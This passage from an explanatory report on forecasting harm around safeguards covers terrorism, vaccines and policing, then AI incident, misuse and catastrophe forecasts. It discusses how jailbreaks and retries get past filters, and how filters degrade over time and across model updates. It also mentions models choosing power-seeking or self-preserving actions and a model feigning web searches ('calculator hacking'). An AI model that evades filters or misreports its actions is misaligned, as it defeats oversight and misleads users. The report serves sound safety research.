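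Bocchino reports a stronger claim by Enders, that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one, so screening changed the type of attack but not the total number. This is hard to test with the yearly totals in Sandler (2003), *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. The sum of 1,131 transnational attacks from 1970 to 1972 and 1,121 from 1973 to 1975 seems to fit the claim, but the yearly count ranged from 264 to 558. A fall of six hijackings a quarter is about 25 a year, which would be hard to see in totals that vary so much, whether or not other attacks replaced them.

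The studies also lack a comparison group. Screening began on one date, so anything else that changed around then could have affected the results. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which would have reduced hijackings even without metal detectors. Clauset, Heger and colleagues argue in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (2010) that groups also change their methods because of rivalry with other groups, public opinion and political events, any of which could have caused the rise in kidnappings. Still, a fall in hijackings and a rise in other hostage-taking is what one would expect if attackers wanted hostages and planes had become harder to seize.

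Attacks can also move to another country. Sandler counts one transnational attack on US soil from 1998 to 2000 and 480 on US interests worldwide. He infers that US defences had deflected attacks abroad without making Americans safe. Some of those attackers may never have planned to strike inside the United States, so 480 is an upper limit on the number of attacks that US defences deflected.

### Vaccines and the strains they leave out

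Displacement can happen without anyone planning it. The bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a cause of pneumonia and meningitis, has about 100 strains, or serotypes, which compete to live in people's noses and throats. The first modern infant vaccine against it, licensed in 2000, covered seven of them, and versions covering 10 and 13 followed about a decade later. As these vaccines removed the targeted strains, others had less competition.

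Bennett, Deloria Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines*, collected more than half a million cases of invasive disease from 47 surveillance sites in 30 countries. In invasive disease, the bacterium reaches the blood or another normally sterile part of the body. For each site with data from before vaccination, they estimated how much disease there would have been without a vaccine by extending the pre-vaccination trend for three years and then holding it flat. The table shows the change six years after sites introduced the 13-strain vaccine.

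| Age | 13 targeted strains | Other strains | All strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | down 94–95% | 2.3 to 3.3 times as much | down 58–74% |
| 65 and over | down 71–77% | 1.7 to 2.3 times as much | down 25–29% |

The ranges for other strains, and for all strains in young children, also cover sites that used the ten-strain vaccine. Among older people at those sites, disease from all strains fell by only 4 to 14 percent, and the true change might be zero. Bennett and colleagues caution that the two groups of sites differed in other ways, so the vaccine may not explain the gap.

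How much vaccination reduces total disease depends largely on the mix of strains beforehand. At a typical site, the 13 targeted strains had caused 91 percent of disease in young children. If disease from those strains falls by 94 percent and disease from other strains triples, the total still falls by about two thirds. In older people, the targeted strains caused a smaller share. If disease from those strains falls by 75 percent and disease from other strains doubles, the total falls only if the targeted strains caused more than 57 percent of it before vaccination.

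Changes in one strain, 19A, are good evidence that the vaccines caused the replacement. 19A became more common after the seven-strain vaccine, which didn't cover it. At sites that switched to the 13-strain vaccine, which covers it, 19A fell by 61 to 79 percent in young children compared with its level before any vaccine. At sites that used the ten-strain vaccine, which doesn't cover it, 19A rose to between 1.6 and 2.3 times its pre-vaccine level. A general change in the bacterium or in hospital testing would not easily explain why 19A fell at one group of sites and rose at the other.

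Strain 3, however, showed no consistent change at either group of sites, even though the 13-strain vaccine targets it. A forecaster who assumed that every targeted strain would decline and every other strain would increase would have been wrong about strain 3.

The results also vary by site. Some sites had lasting declines among older people, while others returned almost to their old rates. Disease from untargeted strains was still rising at some sites after eight years, so the six-year results may overstate the long-term benefit. Bennett and colleagues don't predict whether total disease will return to its old level. Manufacturers have since introduced vaccines that cover 15 and 20 strains.

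### Hot-spot policing

Displacement can also be small or absent. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, cite research suggesting that half of all crime occurs in small "hot spots". Many police departments concentrate patrols there, and critics have long expected this to push crime into nearby areas.

*Hot spots policing effects on crime* (Braga, Papachristos and Hureau, 2012) reviewed 19 studies covering 25 cases and found that concentrated policing prevented crime both in the hot spots and in surrounding areas, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols end, and an arrest in a hot spot may remove someone who also committed crimes on nearby streets. Some crimes also depend on a particular bar or car park, with no equally good location nearby.

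The finding is strong evidence that displacement does not always cancel out protection. It is weaker evidence that crime doesn't move at all, because data from the surrounding streets would not include crimes by a burglar who drives across the city or takes up fraud. Seventeen of the 19 studies were from the United States.

### How to test for displacement

Before a safeguard starts, the analyst should list where harm could move, including other places, times, targets and methods. Without a list, the analyst can easily keep searching until they find an increase that is due to chance, as can happen when searching for an unknown change point.

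The analyst then measures those places before and after the safeguard starts, along with a comparison group that the safeguard can't affect. Streets next to a patrolled area make a poor comparison group, because the patrols will look more effective than they are if crime moves into those streets, and less effective if crime falls there too.

Suppose police increase patrols in one district. Crime there falls from 200 offences a year to 120, but rises from 300 to 310 in the surrounding streets. In similar districts elsewhere in the city, crime falls by 10 percent, from 1,000 offences to 900. Without the extra patrols, crime would presumably have fallen by 10 percent in the patrolled district and the surrounding streets too.

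| Area | Before | Expected after | Actual after | Effect of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled district | 200 | 180 | 120 | −60 |
| Surrounding streets | 300 | 270 | 310 | +40 |
| Both | 500 | 450 | 430 | −20 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a net fall of 70 offences. Judging by the comparison group, 50 of these would have disappeared without the patrols, 20 in the district and 30 in the surrounding streets. The patrols therefore account for a net fall of only 20, with 60 fewer offences in the district and 40 more nearby than there would otherwise have been. If those 40 came from the district, two thirds of the reduction that the patrols achieved there was crime moving to the surrounding streets.

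The net effect is much less certain than the effect in the district. If offences are independent, the 95 percent range for the district is about 23 to 97 fewer offences, so the patrols almost certainly reduced offences there. For both areas together, the range is from 90 fewer to 50 more. A study large enough to detect the direct benefit can easily be too small to show whether there is a net benefit.

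Counts also need to be weighted by harm. If each of the 40 extra offences did twice as much damage as each of the 60 prevented, total harm would have risen. Measurements must also continue long enough to capture slow changes, since untargeted strains were still spreading years after vaccination began and towns can take decades to fill the land behind a levee.

### What makes displacement large

The cases suggest that displacement is largest when a substitute is easy to switch to. A group that can hijack a plane can probably organise a kidnapping, and someone blocked by an AI filter may only need to open another company's chatbot. But a thief who relies on one crowded car park may not find another place as good.

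Whether protection moves harm also depends on the attacker's motive. Sandler describes terrorist groups as taking a long-term view and looking for the weakest defence, so closing one route is unlikely to end a campaign. Many hijackers of the period, however, wanted passage to Cuba or a ransom, which they could not have got by assassinating a diplomat. Among bacteria, constant competition for space in the throat has much the same effect as an attacker's persistence.

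Narrow protection leaves more alternatives open. The vaccines covered at most 13 of about 100 strains in the period studied, and metal detectors protected only aircraft. Enders argues that governments should instead cut off terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because this would make every kind of attack harder. But broad measures may also have little effect. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests from two anti-terrorism laws the United States passed in 1984 or from its bombing of Libya in 1986.

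## How do current AI risk forecasts treat safeguards?

Forecasters treat safeguards in widely different ways in published forecasts of AI risk, and even leaving them out amounts to taking a position. At one extreme, forecasters extend a trend that already includes the effects of past safeguards. At the other, they assume that attackers get past every safeguard an AI developer installs.

### Extending the trend in recorded incidents

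The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI and groups reports of the same event together. One forecast fits a Poisson regression to its yearly totals, with a bend in 2021 that lets growth speed up. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents in year *t* is:

λ(t) = exp(a + b·t + d·max(0, t − 2021))

Here b sets the growth rate before 2021, and d sets the extra growth since then. The full model also allows some curvature and gives recent years more weight.

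The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45 percent a year. The 90 percent range for 2030 is roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The forecasters describe this range as 6 to 11 times as many incidents within five years, but they compare it with the 2024 total of 215. Compared with their 2025 median, it is about 4 to 8 times as many.

When fitted only to data from earlier years, the model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple projection of recent averages. That is reasonable for forecasts one year ahead, but it is little evidence of how accurate the model would be five years ahead.

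Unlike the earlier Poisson model, the equation has no term for a safeguard, but its trend includes the effect of safeguards because developers were already improving filters and training in the years the model uses. That effect is mixed with growth in AI use and in news coverage. Extending the trend assumes that all three keep changing at the same pace. If a new safeguard works much better than past ones, the forecast will be too high.

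The model also can't predict a fall in incidents, because the forecasters don't allow the count in any category to decrease. They acknowledge that a rising total may be too high if policy quickly reduces incidents. They forecast the total first and then divide it among categories, such as misuse by malicious actors, which rises from 76 incidents in 2025 to 691 in 2030. If someone lowered the share for misuse to account for a better filter, the model would move those incidents to other categories, as if preventing misuse always led to an equal number of other incidents.

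### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Incident records contain only past failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that fails to draw out dangerous instructions in one test might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

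Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the worst to expect among *n* queries. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, which also supplies the GEV distribution for floods, suggests that the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

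The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a. In terms of the original probability, this is a power law:

−log p_n = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

The method estimates *a* and *b* from the ten highest-scoring test queries. If the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log p_n by two thirds. The worst query in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 60 attempts, and the worst in a million about once in 15.

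A harmful answer can also become likely across many queries, even when each query is unlikely to produce it. If people send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance of getting it at least once is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50 because some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ten, had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34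 percent for the extreme value method.

The researchers also forecast whether instructions from a business customer might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Their forecasts of the highest probability on multiple-choice questions were off by an average of five percentage points. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in more open situations.

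These forecasts include the effects of any safety training the model has already had, because the researchers measure how that model responds. Testers could also include a filter's effects by sending the queries through it. The method's main assumption is that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the chemical and biological tests, another AI model generated both sets from the same prompt, and the simulated attackers did not learn from failure. Real attackers learn from failure, and a new safeguard gives them a reason to change their queries. Real prompts may be harder to forecast even if attackers don't adapt, since Schwarzer and Niekum's extrapolations from them were too low for every model.

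A strong filter would also leave the method with less data. The method needs ten queries with a measurable chance of success, and a filter may block nearly every query. Even without a filter, Jones and colleagues had to raise the number of attempts per query from 100 to 500 for some substances because too few queries had succeeded.

### Asking experts to imagine a safeguard

Experts can estimate the effect of a safeguard that has no track record yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The table gives the experts' median answers.

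| Condition | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and that the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. It also assumes that leading AI models are proprietary, so people can't download them and strip out the protections.

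Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in the influenza scenario and that the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, about 90 percent. That figure covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much the AI safeguards contribute. Screening would also stop some people who never used AI, so part of the reduction may be in the original 0.3 percent risk rather than in the risk AI adds.

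The experts had to judge for themselves how well the safeguards would work, so each answer includes an unstated guess about how many attackers would get past a filter and what the others would do next. If a test later showed that a filter stops only half of dangerous requests, correcting the 0.4 percent estimate would require asking the experts again.

A conditional forecast can still be useful if its condition is met earlier than expected. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' conditional forecast of 1.5 percent was therefore a better guide to how they viewed the risk at that point than their forecast of 0.3 percent.

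The company Active Site later ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the chance of a large outbreak would double. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit how much the added skill would raise the risk. A safeguard that cut AI's help in the laboratory by 80 percent might therefore reduce the risk by much less than that.

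### What an unconditional estimate hides

Most expert forecasts do not specify safeguards. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest estimates of catastrophic risk from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, made in May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

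These conditions concern how capable AI becomes, and each expert decides what safeguards to assume. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. Others may have assumed little change. Experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

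Two experts can give the same forecast for different reasons. The median forecast for 2050 is 2 percent when no speed of progress is specified. One expert might think the risk is 2 percent whatever developers do. Another might think it is 10 percent without a strong new safeguard and 1 percent with it. If the second expert also thinks developers have an eight in nine chance of adopting the safeguard, their overall estimate is 2 percent too. If developers do adopt it, the first expert should keep the estimate at 2 percent and the second should halve it. Readers can't tell from the published median which expert's view is typical.

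AI models now make similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median of forecasts from four leading models. In September, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050, with individual models ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for 2050. When each model assumed that AI would advance faster than expected, with capability at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast, its risk estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

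The institute has also published preliminary AI-generated forecasts that depend on policy. Asking AI models about many possible safeguards would be far cheaper than repeating an expert survey, and AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges. A forecaster that is good at predicting whether an event will happen may still misjudge how an intervention would change its probability.

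### Multiplying the hazard by e^(−S)

The most explicit treatment of safety work appears in a group of economic models from November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its rate per month is:

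λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the hazard of having a model of capability F in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the model is there. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the hazard of creating stronger models, and it depends on how quickly capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero and grows as the lab does safety research. The hazard halves each time S increases by ln 2 (about 0.69).

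To get the probability of catastrophe over the whole period, Gan adds up the monthly hazard to get a cumulative hazard H and uses the same formula as for floods over 30 years:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months. If the probability is P = 1 − e^(−H), then a P of 0.75 corresponds to an H of ln 4, or about 1.386. H can exceed 1 because it is the number of catastrophes one would expect if they could happen repeatedly. Halving H to 0.693 lowers the probability by only a third, to 50 percent.

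The model also needs a value for how much safety research reduces the hazard. Nobody has measured this, so Gan derived it from another AI Futures Project judgement, that a government cap on risk, checked by outside assessors, would lower the probability from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represented this policy as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual level. Probabilities of 75 and 40 percent correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. The pause adds 0.018 because the existing AI model remains dangerous during that time. Safety research during the pause therefore has to reduce the hazard that follows from 1.386 to 0.493, which means removing 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month.

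The 8.3 percent figure depends heavily on how far the policy is judged to lower the probability. If the policy lowered it only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give about 3.6 percent a month. Gan presents the numbers as implications of one scenario, not as estimates, and shows how the results change when safety research is less productive. In that scenario, if research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both a chosen limit on monthly hazard and a 12-month limit on delay.

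Two companion papers use the same hazard equation. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mainly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases because the model is calibrated so that safety work removes about the same proportion of the hazard whatever the starting risk.

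*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three companies. Requiring each company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the probability from 75 to 53.6 percent. A shared limit on capability research that extends the 18 months to 69 lowers it to 4.1 percent. The size of that difference depends on assuming that safety knowledge keeps accumulating during the extra time and protects against later models. If new models make old methods obsolete, as AISI's results suggest can happen with monitors, slowing down would provide less protection.

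### Why one multiplier is not enough

Multiplying every hazard by the same factor, e^(−S), can't represent a safeguard that stops common failures but misses severe ones. The filter in the earlier example cut total failures by 87.5 percent (S = 2.08), but it cut ordinary failures by 95 percent (S = 3.00) and hard ones by only 20 percent (S = 0.22).

If only hard failures can cause a catastrophe, using the overall figure would greatly overstate the reduction in risk. With an initial cumulative hazard of 1.386, the overall S of 2.08 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 16 percent. The correct S of 0.22 lowers it only to 67 percent.

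A defender of the model could, without contradiction, interpret S as protection against catastrophe alone. Forecasters would then have no easy way to measure S, because nearly all the available data concern ordinary failures.

The multiplier also reduces the danger of using a model and the danger of creating a stronger one by the same proportion. A monitor on deployed models might greatly reduce the first without affecting the second. In Gan's scenario, each contributes half the hazard at full speed, so a monitor that removed all the danger from models in use would still leave a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Forecasters could fix this by giving each hazard its own S, but they would then have to estimate two unknown effects instead of one.

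### Building a forecast from the steps of an attack

Another approach breaks a risk into the steps that lead to harm and estimates each separately. Touzet and colleagues argue that scores on tests of dangerous capabilities should be inputs to such a model, because a score says nothing by itself about how likely or how severe the harm is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each calculates:

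expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every required step, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. The researchers first estimated each number for attackers without useful AI, then estimated how it would change as AI solved harder problems on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and language models acting as experts made them for all nine scenarios. The researchers then drew many random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total loss.

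The AI of 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these decreases partly to the language models, which gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some very large losses. In the scenario that both human experts and language models assessed, the models also predicted a smaller increase in risk. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

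Murray and colleagues say they built these models partly because the usual approach, in which a test score triggers a set of safeguards, can't show how much the safeguards reduce risk. But their own estimates can't show this for AI safeguards either. They assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open model, so the forecast would be the same with a perfect filter as with no filter.

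That assumption is defensible as a worst case, since AISI's testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. It fits a determined criminal group better than an amateur who gives up after an hour. The largest increase in the results is therefore in the scenario where safeguards might stop the most people, although an amateur can also download an open model instead.

The structure can represent safeguards. A filter could lower the number of attackers who get useful help or their chance of completing a particular step, and a monitor could reduce the damage by stopping an attack early. But the forecaster would need to know which attackers each safeguard stops, and average success rates can hide this.

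Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who complete each of three steps 90 percent of the time, and half from unskilled ones, who complete each step 10 percent of the time. The average success rate at every step is 50 percent, so a model that multiplies the averages gives an overall success rate of 12.5 percent. The true rate is 36.5 percent, because the same people tend to succeed at every step. If a safeguard then stops 90 percent of unskilled attempts and 10 percent of skilled ones before they begin, it stops half of all attempts. The model therefore predicts half as many successful attacks, but the actual number falls by only 10 percent.

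Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by building separate scenarios for attackers of different skill. They also acknowledge that criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Good backups help a victim recover from encryption, but not from theft, so a model of the old attack would overstate how much backups help. A scenario model can include such displacement only if someone has thought of the new method and added it.

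The table compares what each method assumes about safeguards and when that assumption would mislead a forecaster.

| Forecast | What it assumes about safeguards | When that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in recorded incidents | They keep improving at the past pace, and incidents never fall | A new safeguard works much better or worse than past ones |
| Extreme values, Jones and colleagues | They stay as they were in the test, and people send the same kinds of query | Attackers adapt, or the developer adds a filter after testing |
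| Survey on biological risk, Forecasting Research Institute | Stated measures are in place, and experts judge their combined effect | The measures work differently from what the experts imagined |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Each expert decides privately what safeguards to expect | Developers or governments adopt a safeguard that some experts had already counted on |
| Hazard models, Gan | Safety knowledge lowers every hazard by the same proportion | A safeguard works better against some hazards than others |
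| Cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues | Attackers get past all safeguards on the AI | Safeguards stop many of the less determined attackers |

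## How would a forecast allow for a new AI safeguard?

A forecaster can estimate how much harm AI would cause without a new filter, then how much of that harm the filter would miss. Engineers estimate floods below a dam in the same way, by working out what the river would do without the dam and then how much water gets past it. The forecaster also has to allow for growing use of AI, people who learn to get around the filter, and kinds of failure that nobody has recorded yet.

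### A forecast for the service with 1,000 failures

The service in the earlier example had 900 ordinary and 100 hard failures a month before its operator installed a filter. The operator wants to know how many failures a month to expect one year from now. All the inputs are invented. Use of the service doubles over the year. The share of ordinary failures that the filter stops falls from 95 to 90 percent, while the share of hard ones stays at 20 percent. New kinds of failure add 40 a month.

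| Kind of failure | Without the filter, after use doubles | Share stopped | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,800 | 90% | 180 |
| Hard to catch | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| Not yet seen | 40 | none assumed | 40 |
| All | 2,040 | | 380 |

A forecaster who applied the old failure rate to the doubled usage would predict 2,000 failures. Another might reduce that by 87.5 percent, because total failures fell by that much when the filter was new, and predict 250, which is about a third too low.

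*Belief at Risk* (2026), which proposes a risk measure for AI agents, uses a flat cut of this kind. It multiplies the risk without controls by 1 − κ, where κ is the fractional drop in the count after the controls were introduced. Another version uses a separate κ for each category, such as privacy or cybersecurity, but it would correct the error here only if the categories separated ordinary failures from hard ones.

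Total failures fall by 62 percent, but hard failures rise from 100 a month to 160 because use doubles and the filter stops only a fifth of them. If an ordinary failure still costs $100 and a hard one $2,000, these two kinds do $338,000 of harm a month, up from $290,000 before the filter. The filter is still worth having, since the same use without it would cause $580,000 of harm a month.

The filter's success rate on hard failures is probably the least certain of these inputs. If it stops none of them, the total is 420 a month. If it stops half, the total is 320, and there are as many hard failures as before the filter was added. The total changes fairly little over this range, but harm from known kinds of failure falls from $418,000 to $218,000.

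The purpose of the forecast determines which success rate the operator should measure most carefully. A change of one percentage point in the success rate on ordinary failures changes the total by 18 failures, compared with only 2 for hard failures. But each hard failure costs more, so one point on hard failures is worth $4,000 a month, compared with $1,800 for ordinary failures.

### Finding the rate without the filter

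When the safeguard is a request filter, the simplest source of data is the log from before the filter started. The operator can also run the filter silently at first, scoring requests without blocking any. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on operating AI agents that write software, recommends a silent trial before a new rule for allocating work takes effect.

Once the filter is blocking requests, the operator can reconstruct the unfiltered rate by adding the blocked requests to those that got through, much as engineers do with the water held back by a dam. The operator has to group attempts by person, because retries inflate the total. If everyone whose ordinary request is blocked tries once more, 900 people make 1,755 attempts, and counting attempts would give almost double the true unfiltered rate. The operator also has to exclude harmless requests that the filter blocked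 by mistake and requests that the model would have refused anyway.

A new model needs a new estimate of how often it will misbehave, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes one before release. The researchers took conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

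For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many of the rates barely changed. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

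Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the real service. With a perfect set-up, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' requests to one model therefore predicted their requests to the next fairly well. But this evidence comes from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and people trying to defeat a new filter have more reason to change what they ask.

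Outside researchers, who can't see a company's private logs, can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### Measuring what gets past the filter

The forecaster needs the filter's success rate at each level of difficulty. The test set in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) offers a template. It sorts requests by how harmful they are and by whether the person asks directly or uses a jailbreak.

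A later benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems that can serve as filters. The best caught 93 to 96 percent of plainly harmful content. The median system caught 11.6 percent of harmful content hidden by the most effective disguise. One system caught 95 percent of disguised harmful requests on average, but it also flagged 82 percent of harmless requests written in a similar style. Few operators could accept that many false alarms, so they need to measure the response curve at the setting they will use.

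A filter's published scores may not carry over to new requests. Young (2025) compared ten filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The one with the best overall score was right on 91.0 percent of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8 percent of new ones, possibly because its training data included the public prompts. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

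Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. If the operator tries 100 hard requests and the filter stops 20, the true share it stops could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 percent. If 200 hard failures reach the filter each month, about 140 to 175 would get past it.

Two levels of difficulty are too few for deliberate misuse, where some people give up within minutes and others persist for weeks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical case that comes closest to the procedure for dams. It concerns beginners who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The developer first estimates how the chance of success grows with the time a person spends, using a version of the assistant that answers every request. Paid testers then try to get past the safeguards, which shows how much extra time it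 takes to get a given number of requests answered. The developer adds the two:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent getting past them

Suppose a harmful project takes 10 days with the unrestricted assistant, and getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. If 30 percent of people who start would spend at least 10 days on it and 5 percent would spend at least 50, the safeguards stop five sixths of those who would otherwise have finished. If 20 percent would spend at least 50 days, they stop only a third. The developer has to ask experts how long people would persist.

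Clymer and colleagues assume that people would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing values that overstate the risk. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

### A year of growth and adaptation

An AI service could realistically double in a year, but its growth rate depends on whether the forecaster counts users or requests. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in a year, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. If failures grow in proportion to requests, a forecast based on user numbers would predict only about a third of the true number of failures.

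Growth can also slow. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the Gemini app had passed a billion users by October. That is a rise of about 54 percent in a year, whereas the number of users more than doubled in the year to May.

Users don't need much skill to reduce the share of ordinary failures the filter stops from 95 to 90 percent. If everyone whose request is blocked rewords it and tries once more, with the same odds, the share who get through rises from 5 to 9.75 percent. For hard failures, one retry raises that share from 80 to 96 percent. The forecast would then be 192 hard failures instead of 160, so it may be optimistic to assume that the filter will keep stopping 20 percent of them.

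Jailbreaks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Within nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent, about as large an increase as in the example. Nobody had written these jailbreaks to beat that detector, so a filter that attackers target directly could become less effective faster.

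Regular retraining can prevent much of this decline. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks instead of 4 percent, with the same low rate of false alarms. An operator who regularly updates the detector could therefore justify assuming a smaller decline. The method works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector can't learn from new types of attack that it misses.

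A model update can weaken a filter more than a year of new jailbreaks if the filter reads the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, imitated an update by slightly altering these representations. Before the change, a filter for toxic comments could tell a toxic comment from a harmless one at least 85 percent of the time when given one of each. Afterwards it did no better than guessing, but its average confidence had fallen by only 14 percent. Real updates may affect filters differently. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such filters for every new model version.

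*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a drop in a filter's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent can go unnoticed for days or weeks, because the filter produces no error signal until someone supplies the correct labels.

### Allowing for failures nobody has seen

The operator could estimate the 40 failures of unseen kinds from its own past logs. Suppose that in past years, kinds of failure missing from one year's log were, a year later, causing about 20 failures a month per 2 million sessions. At 4 million sessions, that rate gives 40 failures a month. The forecast assumes that the filter stops none of them, since nobody can test the filter on an unknown kind of failure.

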